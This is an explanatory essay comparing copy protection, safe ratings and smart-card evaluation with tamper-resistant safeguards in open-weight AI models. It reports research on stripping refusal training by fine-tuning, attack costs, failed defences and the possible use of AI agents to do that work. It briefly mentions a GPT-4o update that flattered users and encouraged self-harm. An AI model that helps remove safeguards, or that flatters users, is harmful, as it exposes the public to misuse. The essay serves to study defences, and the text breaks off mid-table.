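# What copy protection, software protection and tamper-resistant hardware teach about safeguards in open-weight AI models

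## Protecting an object that the attacker already holds

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone may download, run and alter. Many developers train such a model to refuse requests for certain kinds of harmful help before they publish it, but anyone who downloads it can try to undo that training. Makers of computer games, television set-top boxes, bank cards and safes have faced a similar problem for decades, because they want an object to keep behaving in a certain way while it is in the hands of the person they want to constrain.

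That person is the *holder*, someone who has the protected object and can study or alter it without supervision. The holder is usually the customer, but he may also be a thief. CheckMATE (2024), an academic workshop on the subject, gives the stolen smartphone as a typical case, along with the pay-TV channel. Security researchers speak of "man-at-the-end" attacks because the attacker is at the end of the line, where the product arrives. A survey of the field, *Man-At-The-End attacks* (2015), calls his access to the target limitless and authorized. Ordinarily he has bought the object and has not broken in anywhere to get it.

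### A lock that its owner can watch

Strangers attack a bank's website every day, but the bank sees the attempts. It can slow them down, block an account, fix a flaw the same evening or, if all else fails, take the site offline. The maker of a game disc can do none of this once the disc has left the shop. The buyer can attack the copy protection ten thousand times, take two years over it, and buy a second disc if the first is ruined. The maker learns that an attack has succeeded when the buyer chooses to tell somebody, and can then fix the flaw only in new discs.

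AI companies host some models themselves and release others for anyone to download. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. After an update of GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

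A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer gate access, monitor use or roll back the release, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI. The framework calls publication one-directional because a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. A little control remains because the sites that host models can take one down. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts this as a significant barrier for casual users, though a motivated person can still use a saved copy.

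### Open weights, safeguards and tampering

Suppose a company trains a chat model and, near the end of training, shows it many questions about making toxins, each paired with a refusal. The model learns to refuse such questions. The company then publishes the model's weights, a file of several billion numbers that determine what the model outputs for a given input. Anna downloads the file, runs the model on a rented computer, asks about a toxin and gets a refusal. She then trains the model a little further on her own examples of such questions with answers, which changes the weights slightly, and the model stops refusing.

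The company built in a *safeguard*, which here means a property trained into a model so that it refuses, or is unable, to help with a given kind of harm. Bengio and colleagues use the word more broadly for any protective measure, including filters that screen questions and answers on a company's own servers. A developer can publish a filter along with the weights, but the filter is a separate program, and as Casper and colleagues point out, a user who has the model can easily disable it. A protection therefore has to be in the weights themselves if it is to last once someone else has the model.

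A model that refuses to answer a question may still have the knowledge to answer it, as Anna's model did. If the company had kept texts about toxins out of the training data, stopping the refusals would have helped her little, because she would also have had to teach the model the subject.

Anna's method was *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on additional data. Most people who fine-tune use the same operation for harmless purposes, such as getting a model to draft legal documents or handle a minority language. Tse and colleagues add that harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken safeguards.

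*Tampering* is changing a model's weights or internal workings to remove a safeguard. Fine-tuning is the commonest way, but Mazeika (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a talk on defences against it, counts any attack that edits the weights. The word comes from older trades and fits a little awkwardly. NIST, the US standards institute, defines tampering as an intentional but unauthorized act that modifies a system, whereas whoever publishes weights has more or less invited the world to modify them. (The glossary of Bengio and colleagues keeps the word for something else again, secret interference with a system during its development.)

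*Tamper resistance* is the effort an attacker who holds the object needs to defeat its protection. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the designer's task to arranging the gears of a clock so that a person with the clock and a toolkit cannot make it strike a certain number. Today's models fall short of this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes their safeguards as relatively easy to remove, and according to Casper and colleagues, some successful tampering takes minutes of work and tens of dollars.

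### DRM, protected software and protected chips

Digital rights management, or *DRM*, is technology that limits what a buyer can do with a copy of a digital work. Schneier (2000), in *The Fallacy of Trusted Client Software*, listed what companies were then selling: e-mail that nobody could read after a set date, music and video files that buyers could not copy, and documents that they could read but not print. Most such products rely on encryption, and they fail because the buyer has the key. Outsiders often assume instead that any code can be cracked, but Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that one code, the one-time pad, is unbreakable by any method, as Princeton CITP's *Why Unbreakable Codes Don't Make Unbreakable DRM* notes. The writer Cory Doctorow, in his *Microsoft Research DRM talk*, starts from the ordinary case, in which a sender gives the key to a receiver he trusts and an attacker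 intercepts the message. With a film on a disc, the receiver and the attacker are the same person. His player must contain the key for him to watch the film, so, as *Why DRM Doesn't Work* (2007) argues about the DVD, somebody can always try to extract it.

Software protection applies the same idea to programs. Collberg, in *Engineering Code Obfuscation*, divides what the defender wants to protect into data, such as cryptographic keys and media streams, and code, such as security checks and trade secrets. His slides for *Man-At-The-End Attacks and Defenses* (Collberg, 2017) show a simplified program for a set-top box. The program checks whether a customer called Bob has paid for the sports channel and, if so, lets him watch. It also checks whether anyone has altered the program and, if so, runs a routine named "punish_bob". Both checks run on Bob's own box, so he can watch them run, find the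 place where the program decides, and change it. The defender therefore makes the code hard to read (obfuscation), hinders the tools that would let Bob step through it, or has a remote server check that the program is intact. *Design, Implementation, and Automation of a Risk Management Approach* (2023) states that such measures are meant to delay attacks and make them a poor investment, and nobody in the field expects them to stop every attack.

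Tamper-resistant hardware keeps the secret in an object that is physically hard to open, rather than in ordinary memory. The chip in a bank card, for example, uses a secret key to respond to the terminal's challenges without revealing it, so a thief who wants to duplicate the card has to attack the chip itself. Smart meters raise a similar problem because the utility relies on a device in the home of the customer who pays the bill. Schneier thought secure hardware was the only real option for a seller who insists on controlling a copy, and expected it to delay professionals by a few years.

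An open-weight model has fewer means of protection than any of these. A game is a program, so it can inspect itself while it runs, and a bank card is a device that its issuer built. Published weights are a table of numbers, and the holder chooses the software and the machine that run them.

### Broken in the end, and sometimes worth buying

This section examines the claim that protection of this kind is eventually broken but can still be worth having. There is little dispute that it is eventually broken. *How Professional Hackers Understand Protected Code while Performing Attack Tasks* (2017), which comes from a European project to develop such protections, acknowledges that they are imperfect in theory and in practice, and that a motivated attacker with enough time and resources may eventually defeat them. For AI models, Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can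 undo any safeguard, and that designers can therefore hope only to make this sufficiently onerous.

A protection can be effective even if attackers eventually defeat it. *Extended Report on the Obfuscated Integration of Software Protections* (2019) counts a protection as effective if it saves the provider more income than it costs to deploy, and delaying attackers can be enough to achieve this. For example, a publisher might spend 50,000 euros protecting a program that pirates crack after four months. If the protection brought in 200,000 euros of sales during those months that would otherwise have been lost to free copies, the publisher is 150,000 euros better off.

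This standard does not carry over to models unchanged, because it measures only the provider's finances. If somebody strips the safeguard from a published model and does harm with it, most of the loss falls on strangers. A developer could therefore decide that a safeguard is not worth the money even though it would greatly benefit everyone else, or be satisfied with one that does little for the public.

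Schneier rejects most of this. He writes that almost any countermeasure works against the average user, but none works against the skilled attacker. Most systems, he argues, need to withstand the smartest attacker, because one person who breaks a system can write a point-and-click tool that lets anyone break it. He therefore considers building them futile. He is surely right about software that an ordinary computer can run and copy. But his argument holds only where the attacker's success comes in a form that other people can use. Schneier also allows that keeping honest people honest is sometimes good enough.

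### What "broken" can mean

People who argue about whether a protection works are often talking about different kinds of break. In an *expert break*, one skilled person or team defeats the protection once. In a *published break*, the method becomes public, so others with the skill and equipment can repeat it. In a *mass break*, ordinary users get a working copy, or a tool that makes one, and need no skill of their own. These often happen in that order, but a mass break can happen without a published one, for example when pirates give away a cracked game and keep their method secret.

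Suppose a chain of laundrettes sells prepaid cards that store the balance on a chip. A doctoral student with access to a university microscope tries to change the balance. She ruins four cards and succeeds on the fifth, in the eleventh week. This is an expert break, and a newspaper correctly reports that the laundry card has been cracked. It becomes a published break when she releases her method, but the chain's takings do not change, because free washing isn't worth eleven weeks in a laboratory and the next card would take nearly as long. The card is still secure against the chain's ordinary customers. If every card instead shared a single password, and the student put it into a phone app that refilled any card in two seconds, the chain would have a mass break by the weekend.

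Anna's model is closer to the app, because tampering with it produces another file, which she can upload as easily as she downloaded the original. Tse and colleagues note that a single malicious fine-tune can put a compromised model in the hands of many users. Bengio and colleagues observe that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove a safeguard, but this is less reassuring than it seems, since those users only need to find a copy modified by someone who had both. Size helps somewhat, because the largest models need expensive computers just to run, and Tse and colleagues expect misuse of those models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors.

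It is also harder to tell when a model's safeguard has been broken than when a game's copy protection has, because a cracked game either starts or doesn't. The post on *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* notes that a safeguard doesn't break at a clear moment, because the dangerous ability returns gradually and researchers still disagree about how to measure it. A model that has stopped refusing may still give wrong or useless answers, so anyone who reports a broken safeguard should say which questions the model now answers, and how well.

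### What the value might depend on

Experience with copy protection and similar safeguards suggests that the value of a breakable protection depends on how much money, skill and equipment an attack takes, and which attackers those requirements keep out. It also depends on how long the protection needs to last. Denuvo, a commercial protection for PC games, can be worth its fee if it lasts through the weeks when a game sells best, but a dangerous ability in a published model may be as useful to a criminal in the third year as in the first month.

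Protection also depends on what the designer wants to protect. A smart card has to hide a key, while a safeguard that makes a model refuse has to keep the holder from changing the model's behaviour, which may be easier or harder. It also matters whether a successful attack can be copied, because later attackers can then use the first one's result instead of repeating the work. After a break, a pay-TV company can send its subscribers new cards and stop accepting the old ones, but a developer cannot replace or disable weights that are already on other people's disks.

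Many countries also have laws against defeating copy protection or supplying the tools to do it, and these laws may have prevented some of the copying that the technology is credited with preventing. They assume that buyers have no permission to alter what they bought. It is not obvious what such laws could forbid someone to do with an open-weight model that its publisher meant people to change.

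## Raising the cost of attack, and which attackers it stops

*Cost imposition* means protecting something by increasing the money or skill needed to attack it, without claiming to make attack impossible. The argument for it has four premises: attackers differ in budget and skill; a safeguard increases the money or skill needed to remove it; some attackers therefore can't remove it; and those who still can would do less harm in total than all the attackers would have done without the safeguard. There are objections to all four premises, and the last is the most doubtful.

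### Where the premises are weak

Attackers differ in skill, and some developers' stated fears are about the less skilled ones. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Anthropic as saying it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain or make weapons of mass destruction. A modest barrier might stop such people, but only if they have to remove the safeguards themselves rather than download a model someone else has stripped. In a 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper counted about 7,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that had been explicitly tuned to lack safeguards. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, hundreds of stripped versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss have appeared since its release. The argument for such barriers is therefore strongest for a new model,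 before anyone has shared a stripped version.

The second premise has to be tested by experiment. A safeguard might add ten minutes or a month to the attacker's work, and the developer may not be able to tell which from its own tests.

Making an attack more expensive may not deter anyone, because an attacker can switch to a model that never had the safeguard or pay the extra cost if it is small compared with the rest of the plan. The Effective Altruism Forum post that compared safeguards to the gears of a clock makes the second point about biological weapons. People who can pay for the laboratory work may not be put off by another 10,000 dollars for the software.

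The fourth premise fails if the few attackers whom the safeguard doesn't stop are the most dangerous. This is quite likely, since the money, patience and skill needed to get past a safeguard also help in committing the crime. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, distinguish an average-case problem, in which ordinary users strip a safeguard by accident, from a worst-case problem, in which the developer wants to stop every adversary. They argue that where misuse could do critical harm, failing to stop a determined adversary amounts to failing to prevent the harm. They allow that a defence which only makes attacks harder on average could still have some value.

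A barrier that stops only attackers with little money or skill may still stop the ones the model would help most. A rich and competent group can hire a microbiologist, so a chat model may add little to what it could already do. A person with 100 dollars and no training can't hire one, and the model may determine whether that person can carry out an attack at all.

### A thousand invented attackers

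The following numbers are invented. Suppose 1,000 people want to strip the safeguard from a model, and each has a limit on what they would spend to do it. The last two columns give the harm the stripped model would add to each person's efforts, in arbitrary units, under two assumptions. The first is that money multiplies what the model contributes, because it pays for equipment and staff to act on the model's advice. The second is that a lot of money replaces the model, because it buys human experts.

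| Most he would spend | People | Added harm per person, if money multiplies the model's help | Added harm per person, if money replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 dollars | 600 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 dollars | 250 | 2 | 2 |
| 5,000 dollars | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| 50,000 dollars | 40 | 60 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 dollars | 10 | 600 | 0 |

A barrier of 200 dollars stops the 600 people in the first row, or 60 percent of the attackers. A barrier of 10,000 dollars stops 950 people, or 95 percent.

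If money multiplies the model's help, the thousand people would do 10,000 units of harm. The 200-dollar barrier prevents 600 units (6 percent), and the 10,000-dollar barrier prevents 1,600 (16 percent). The ten people in the last row, whom neither barrier stops, account for 6,000 units. If money replaces the model, the total is 2,000 units, and the same two barriers prevent 30 and 80 percent of it.

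The share of attackers stopped is therefore a poor guide to the share of harm prevented. For small-scale fraud the two may be close, because total damage grows roughly in proportion to the number of fraudsters. For an engineered epidemic they could differ greatly. A developer can't easily tell which case is closer to the truth because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, the risk depends partly on the resources and goals of people outside the developer's control.

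### TAR: rehearsing the attack before release

The effort needed to get past a barrier is easier to study. Researchers usually measure it in fine-tuning steps. In each step, the model processes a small batch of examples, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to bring the model's output closer to the examples. A handful of steps is enough to undo ordinary refusal training.

In 2024 Rishub Tamirisa, Mazeika and colleagues tried to do much better with a method called TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. They start from a model that already has some weaker safeguard. The training program then plays the attacker: it fine-tunes the model on hazardous material for several steps and looks at the result. It works out which small change to the weights would have left the attacked model worse at the hazardous subject, and makes that change to the weights as they were before the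 attack. At the same time it makes a correction that preserves the model's ordinary abilities. Then it repeats the whole cycle with another simulated attack. In symbols, the program looks for the weights θ that minimise

$$\lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\mathrm{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]\;+\;\lambda_{\mathrm{retain}}\,L_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here attack(θ) is the model's weights after a simulated attack, and 𝔼 is the average over the simulated attacks. The first loss, L_TR, is low when the attacked model is still useless to the attacker. The second, L_retain, is low when the unattacked model still does everything else well. The two λs set how much each loss counts.

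The result depended heavily on how Mazeika and colleagues defined "useless". An earlier approach rewarded the model for making the attacker's errors as large as possible. The errors shot up in the first few steps of the simulated attack and then fell back, so the attacker only had to keep going. When they instead rewarded the model for spreading its predictions evenly across the possible next words, the simulated attack eventually failed at every step.

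Mazeika and colleagues assumed that an attacker would run a limited number of fine-tuning steps, perhaps 1,000 to 5,000. They reasoned that he would not spend a significant fraction of what the model had cost to train, because for that much he could train his own model without the safeguard. No safeguard of this kind can therefore force an attacker to spend more than it would cost him to train his own model. The researchers tested TAR against 28 attacks and reported that it resisted up to 5,000 steps. In the abstract of their preprint they wrote "thousands of steps", but they changed this to "hundreds" in the version published at the ICLR conference in 2025.

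### What happened when others tried

Qi and colleagues took the released TAR model and its makers' own code and repeated three of the published attacks five times each, changing only the random numbers used in training. They measured success with the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of specialist knowledge that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Random guessing scores 25 percent. In the original results, two of the three attacks had failed completely and the third had raised the model's score to about 45 percent. When Qi and colleagues repeated them, the best of the five runs for each attack scored above 60 percent, close to the model's score before TAR.

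The original numbers weren't wrong, since Qi and colleagues found that they were within the range of the five runs. But an attacker can try five times and keep the best result, at five times a small cost. The TAR preprint's main result was the mean over all 28 attacks, and in the biology tests 20 of the 28 were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same data with different settings. That average may describe the result for someone who picks one attack at random and tries only once. The relevant measure for cost imposition is the cost of the cheapest attack that works, plus the cost of the failed attempts before it.

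Qi and colleagues also found that the defences had not removed the knowledge they targeted. When they fine-tuned the TAR model on biology texts it was never meant to forget, it largely recovered its score on the hazardous questions. Similarly, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples brought back much of the harmful behaviour in a model protected by RepNoise, a defence that tries to turn a model's internal processing of harmful questions into noise. Harmless text can't have taught the models the answers, so the answers must still have been in the models.

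Results like these led to calls for a common test, and Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built one, *TAMPERBENCH*. They subjected 21 open-weight models of up to about 8 billion parameters to nine attacks each. Five of the models were versions of Meta's Llama 3 to which other researchers had added defenses. Two of the attacks were ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, as a careless customer might do it. For each model and attack, they ran an automatic search over 40 settings and kept the most damaging result, roughly as a persistent attacker would.

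They excluded any result in which the model lost more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test. This was sensible, because an attacker has no use for a model that complies with every request but has lost its knowledge. Without this condition, the most "successful" attack on one model lowered its score from 59 percent to 18 percent.

All 21 models failed under at least one attack, scoring above 0.74 for harmful answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The score reflects how specific and convincing the answers are as well as whether the model refuses. The undefended models of 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. The choice of attack hardly mattered, since the six that trained the model on harmful data averaged between 0.76 and 0.84. In smaller trials, Hossain and colleagues raised the scores of models of 32 and 70 billion parameters to 0.86 and 0.93 with only 64 harmful examples.

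TAR reduced the worst score by 0.12, but the model with TAR scored about 18 percent on the general knowledge test, against about 45 for the same model without it. Hossain and colleagues then built seven defences and applied each to three models. None held up against the full set of attacks while leaving the model useful. The defences did better when the researchers limited the attack to at most 64 steps and made only 2 percent of the data harmful. Against this weaker attack, and after some tuning, a defence called Booster reduced one model's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07. That offers some protection against accidents and half-hearted attempts, but in the invented table it would stop only the least determined of the 600 people in the first row.

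Hossain and colleagues varied the settings, while Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, asked what happens when the attacker keeps training. The defender has to settle on a defence before release, and the attacker then decides how long to train. Of the fifteen recent defences they surveyed, some try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour, and others try to make it unusable if someone trains it to behave harmfully. They argue that all fifteen rely on limited assumptions about the attacker, such as a short simulated attack, which a real attacker doesn't have to follow.

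They applied six of the defences to four models and fine-tuned each defended model at three training speeds, making three passes through 9,000 harmful examples each time, for a total of 72 runs. In every run the model ended up more harmful than it was at release, by an average of 0.372 on the same 0-to-1 scale. In most runs harmfulness rose during the first pass, just as it did in undefended models. On Llama 3.1, at the fastest training speed, the six defended models ended up almost as harmful as the undefended one, scoring between 0.515 and 0.527 compared with 0.528.

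One combination withstood the attack. The VAA defence kept the Zephyr model below 0.07 throughout, although the defended model was noticeably less capable from the start (0.425 against 0.664 on a set of general questions). In some other runs the attacker got a harmful model that had lost part of its general ability. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once per setting, and they acknowledge that three passes is a limited budget, so VAA might fail against a longer attack.

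### Leaving the knowledge out

All these defences start with a model that has already learned the dangerous subject. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to keep the subject out of the training data. They drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on subjects related to biological weapons and checked every training document against it. In the stricter version, they dropped any document containing at least two of the terms, which removed about 8 percent of the data. In the milder version, a second program checked the flagged documents in the last phase of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computation as training. They then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the filtered data and some on the unfiltered data.

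The filtered models did about as well as the others on general tests and much worse on the hazardous biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues then attacked them with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated harmless text, the test that TAR and RepNoise had failed, did not bring the hazardous knowledge back, which is good evidence that it really was missing.

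A model trained on filtered data can still use a fact it never learned if somebody gives it the relevant paper, and the filtered models did well on an open-book version of the biology test. Adding a safeguard called circuit breaking prevented this, but combining the open book with fine-tuning defeated every defence the researchers had. However, an attacker who can find the right paper may not need much help from the model. Filtering also doesn't seem to work for behaviour that requires no special knowledge, such as producing abuse.

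### The 200-dollar estimate

The forum post with the clock estimates that ten thousand steps cost about 200 dollars in computing. O'Brien and colleagues report that each attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, so the estimate assumes a price of just under six dollars per processor per hour. The attacks of Zloczower and colleagues ran to 3,375 steps with smaller batches and presumably cost a fraction of that.

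Apart from the lack of a clear breaking point, the post gives two caveats. The model was small, and the largest ones have over a hundred times as many parameters. The test also measures a stand-in for dangerous ability, and nobody knows exactly how the two are related. One can add that 10,000 steps was the longest attack O'Brien and colleagues tried. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) treats 10,000 steps as the amount of fine-tuning that restores the lost performance, but the experiment stopped there, so 200 dollars is the price of that attack and only a rough estimate of the price of breaking the safeguard.

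O'Brien and colleagues admit that this is not much. Anyone who can manage 100 steps, they write, almost certainly has the computers, code and expertise to manage more, and a few thousand extra steps cost very little. They have more hope that attackers will struggle to get the data. Their own attack used a ready-made collection of documents from the makers of WMDP, who spent over 200,000 dollars on their data and tests. An attacker who had to assemble something similar might need tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert help, and truly dangerous material would be harder to find than this fairly harmless substitute. If they are right, a real attack would cost much closer to 10,000 dollars than to 200. But data is a weaker sort of barrier, because the first person to assemble such a collection can give it away. O'Brien and colleagues also say that it is not well understood how the effort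 of collecting dangerous data relates to the data's effect on a model.

The computing needed for an attack might rise with the size of the model. The forum post calls this the crux for any plan to make attacks too expensive, and reports no known published measurements. Some now exist. In the work on protein language models, which learn from the sequences of proteins as chat models learn from text, fine-tuning on the excluded viral proteins restored the filtered models' performance almost completely, but larger models took more computing to restore. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) gives a less encouraging result for language models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. As models grow, the attacker needs less data in proportion to the computing that went into training them. The absolute cost of an attack can still rise, but more slowly than the developer's own bill.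 Filtering still holds up better than "unlearning", which tries to suppress knowledge after training. At the largest size, a model with a leading unlearning safeguard needed 13 times less data to recover than a model whose makers had removed the hazardous words before training.

A stronger method may also be on the way. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filter the data and also push the model away from the unwanted subject throughout training. They tested this on ordinary medical knowledge, with a model of 1 billion parameters. An attacker needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning data to match an unfiltered model as after filtering alone. If the same factor applied to the model of O'Brien and colleagues, which nobody has shown, the attack would cost 4,000 dollars instead of 200. That would stop the 250 invented attackers with 1,000 dollars as well as the first 600, but not the hundred with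 5,000.

### When AI agents do the engineering

An estimate of computing costs leaves out skill. An attacker has to prepare the data, get the training program to run, notice when it has gone wrong and try again. For a person who has never trained a model, this may be a much bigger obstacle than 200 dollars. The skill required is about the same for 100 training steps as for 10,000, so a safeguard that withstands more steps raises the attacker's computing costs without requiring much more skill.

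AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, can increasingly do this work. The forum post calls engineering skill a fragile barrier because AI companies are openly trying to automate AI research. Once an agent can do the engineering, whether tamper resistance stops an attacker depends largely on what the attacker can afford. In the invented example, if hiring a discreet engineer for a week costs 5,000 dollars and the computing costs 200, the barrier is 5,200 dollars and stops 950 of the thousand attackers. An agent that does the same week's work for 50 dollars lowers the barrier to 250 dollars, which stops 600.

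The agent might refuse, but fine-tuning is a routine job, and the request looks innocent until the agent sees the data. An attacker can also use an open-weight model whose refusals somebody has already removed, if it is good enough at engineering.

Agents are less help in obtaining the dangerous data that a filtered model lacks, at least while that data is hard to find. An unskilled attacker also has trouble knowing whether he has succeeded. Researchers can test a restored model on more than a thousand questions with known answers, but even that is only a proxy for dangerous capability. Someone who knows no microbiology cannot tell whether a fluent, detailed answer about a pathogen is correct, and the agent that did the engineering for him may be unable to check it either.

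## Safe ratings and other measures of an attacker's effort

Some tampering experiments measure an attacker's effort in training steps, others in harmful examples or dollars, which makes it hard to tell whether one safeguard is stronger than another. Safe makers had a similar problem, because calling a safe strong means little until people agree on who is attacking it, with which tools, and what counts as getting in.

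### How a safe earns its class

UL 687 is a US standard for burglary-resistant safes, named after the testing organisation Underwriters Laboratories. ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011) lists ten classes. In their names, TL means that the safe resists tools, TR a cutting torch and TX explosives. The number is the minutes it must hold out, and X6 means that the testers may attack all six sides. Elkins and Farrar (2000), in *Department of Defense Physical Security Equipment Guide*, a US Navy handbook, give the permitted tools. Four of the classes show the range:

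| Class | Permitted tools | Surfaces attacked | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL-15 | Hand tools, picking tools, portable power tools, drills up to half an inch, devices that apply pressure | Door and front | 15 |
| TL-30 | The TL-15 tools, plus abrasive cutting wheels and power saws | Door and front | 30 |
| TRTL-30X6 | The TL-30 tools, plus impact tools and a cutting torch | Door and whole body | 30 |
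| TXTL-60X6 | The TRTL-30X6 tools, plus nitroglycerine or an equally powerful explosive | Door and whole body | 60 |

Testers count as having broken into a safe if they open the door or cut a hole of 6 square inches (2 inches by 3, for example), according to American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*. The guide is a manufacturer's account, not the text of the standard.

The test counts only net working time. The same manufacturer explains in *UL Rated Safes* that the clock can stop while the testers change tools, and that they study the safe's drawings before they start. If tool changes counted, a slow crew would earn the safe a better class. A TL-30 safe therefore holds for thirty minutes of actual cutting and drilling by people who know where to drill, and a real burglary would normally take longer.

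Even this simple unit causes confusion. Elkins and Farrar call the UL figures "man-minutes", but the manufacturer says two testers have 30 minutes of working time together, which would be 60 man-minutes. A buyer who confused the two measures would misjudge the effort the safe was tested against by a factor of two.

The class also covers only the attacks the testers tried. Testers can certify a TL-30 safe without attacking its back, and a burglar who can reach the back can attack that instead of the door.

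### Resistance units

The European standard, EN 1143-1, replaces minutes with a score. Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014) reproduces the 2012 edition, from which the figures here come. (It is no longer the current edition in Britain, where the identical text, BSI's *Secure storage units* (2012), went out of force in May 2019.) For each attack the testers calculate

$$V = \Big(\sum t\Big)\times c \;+\; \sum BV$$

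Here Σt is the total working time in minutes. Each tool has a coefficient, in resistance units per minute, and c is the highest coefficient among the tools used. Each tool also has a basic value, BV, which the testers add once, no matter how long they use the tool.

The basic value reflects how hard it is to get the tool, carry it to the safe and learn to use it. The coefficient accounts for noise, smoke and fumes, which make people more likely to notice the burglary. A minute with a screwdriver counts for 5 units, and a minute with the heaviest equipment, which testers may use only on strongrooms, counts for 35.

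Suppose the testers attack a safe with an electric building hammer that has a coefficient of 10 and a basic value of 25. After 12 minutes they have made a hole big enough for a block 125 millimetres across, which the standard calls partial access. Leaving aside the few units added for the hammer's chisel, the score is 12 × 10 + 25 = 145 units. In a second attack they need 20 minutes to open the door wide enough for complete access, and the score is 20 × 10 + 25 = 225 units. Grade IV requires 120 units for partial access and 180 for complete access, and grade V requires 180 and 270, so the safe is grade IV.

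If the testers had also used a tool with a coefficient of 15, even for one minute, every minute of the attack would have counted for 15. They would have had reason to do so only if it saved a lot of time, because the standard requires them to choose the tools and plan of attack most likely to produce the lowest score. They may also make exploratory attacks first. The result is an estimate of the lowest-scoring attack that the rules allow.

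According to the standard, the results depend on the testing team's skill, and real burglaries are likely to take considerably longer than tests. The standard excludes picking the lock without damage because a separate standard covers locks.

### Containers for secrets

Both standards assume a thief who doesn't mind leaving a ruined safe behind. A spy wants his entry to go unnoticed, because an owner who knows that somebody has read his papers can change the codes or cancel the plan. The US government therefore rates its containers for classified documents separately against several kinds of entry. The specification that Elkins and Farrar quote defines *surreptitious* entry as the kind that a qualified inspector could not detect afterwards. *Covert* entry is the kind that the user would normally miss but an expert could find. *Forced* entry leaves obvious damage.

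In 2000 the best container still on sale, Class 5, had to resist surreptitious entry for 20 man-hours, covert entry for 30 man-minutes and forced entry for 10 man-minutes. Class 6 had the same ratings for surreptitious and covert entry but none for forced entry. Both were approved for top-secret papers. Burglary-resistant safes were not allowed to hold classified material, even if they could resist explosives for an hour.

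A safe may be rated to resist a crowbar for ten minutes and a patient expert for twenty hours. The times differ because a forced entry is likely to draw a response while it is happening, or at least to be discovered the next morning, whereas a successful surreptitious entry never draws a response.

### Why minutes are enough

A safe that holds for a quarter of an hour is useful if somebody arrives within a quarter of an hour. Let D be the minute at which an alarm detects the burglars, R the minutes that the response takes after that, and T the minute at which they get in. The safe has done its job if

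$$T > D + R$$

The owner benefits only from T − D, the working time the burglars still need when the alarm sounds. Similarly, under the Department of Defense's *Design to Resist Forced Entry* (2020), designers of protected buildings establish the response times first and then the delay that the barriers must provide.

Suppose a vibration sensor on a jeweller's safe sounds at minute 2 and the police arrive 12 minutes later, at minute 14. A safe that takes 15 minutes to open is still shut, with a minute to spare. One that takes 10 minutes is already empty, and the burglars left up to four minutes earlier. The extra five minutes of resistance save the contents, while a further 45 would mainly help if the police were late. A better sensor may be a cheaper improvement. If the only alarm on the 15-minute safe is a switch on its door, it sounds when the door opens at minute 15, and the police arrive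 at minute 27.

Without the alarm, burglars who enter at seven on Friday evening have 61 hours before the jeweller returns at eight on Monday morning. That is 244 times what they need to open the 15-minute safe, and 61 times what they need for the strongest class in UL 687. If the jeweller paid for a much better safe, the burglars would have to work longer, but they would still get in.

That is too strong in one respect, since a better safe also takes better tools and more skill to open, and some burglars have neither. Neighbours may also hear the drilling. But the need for tools and skill doesn't depend on how many minutes the safe resists, and neighbours who hear the drilling serve as an alarm. EN 1143-1 is written on the assumption that some kind of alarm is available. Its coefficients give more points to noisy tools, and from grade III upwards every safe must have a cable hole for an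 alarm or be prepared for connecting one.

### Scoring attacks on smart cards

A thief can take a smart card home, so its maker can't rely on an alarm to interrupt the attack. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, rates attacks by *attack potential*, a points score for what the attacker must have. *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards*, published by European certification bodies, contains separate tables for smart cards. The points below come from its 2013 edition.

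Evaluators attack the card and score each successful attack on five main factors: the time it took, the attacker's expertise, the attacker's knowledge of the card's design, the number of cards needed and the equipment used. They score every factor twice, once for finding the attack and showing that it works, and once for repeating it on another card, assuming the next attacker has the first one's instructions. The two scores correspond to the *first-break cost*, the effort the first successful attack takes, and the *repeat cost*, the effort each later one takes.

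Take the laundry card that the doctoral student defeated with a university microscope in the eleventh week, on her fifth card. If the microscope counts as specialised equipment, the scores are roughly these:

| Factor | Finding the attack | Repeating it on another card | Repeating it if all cards share a password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 (over a month) | 8 (over a month) | 0 (under an hour) |
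| Expertise | 5 (expert) | 4 (expert) | 0 (layman) |
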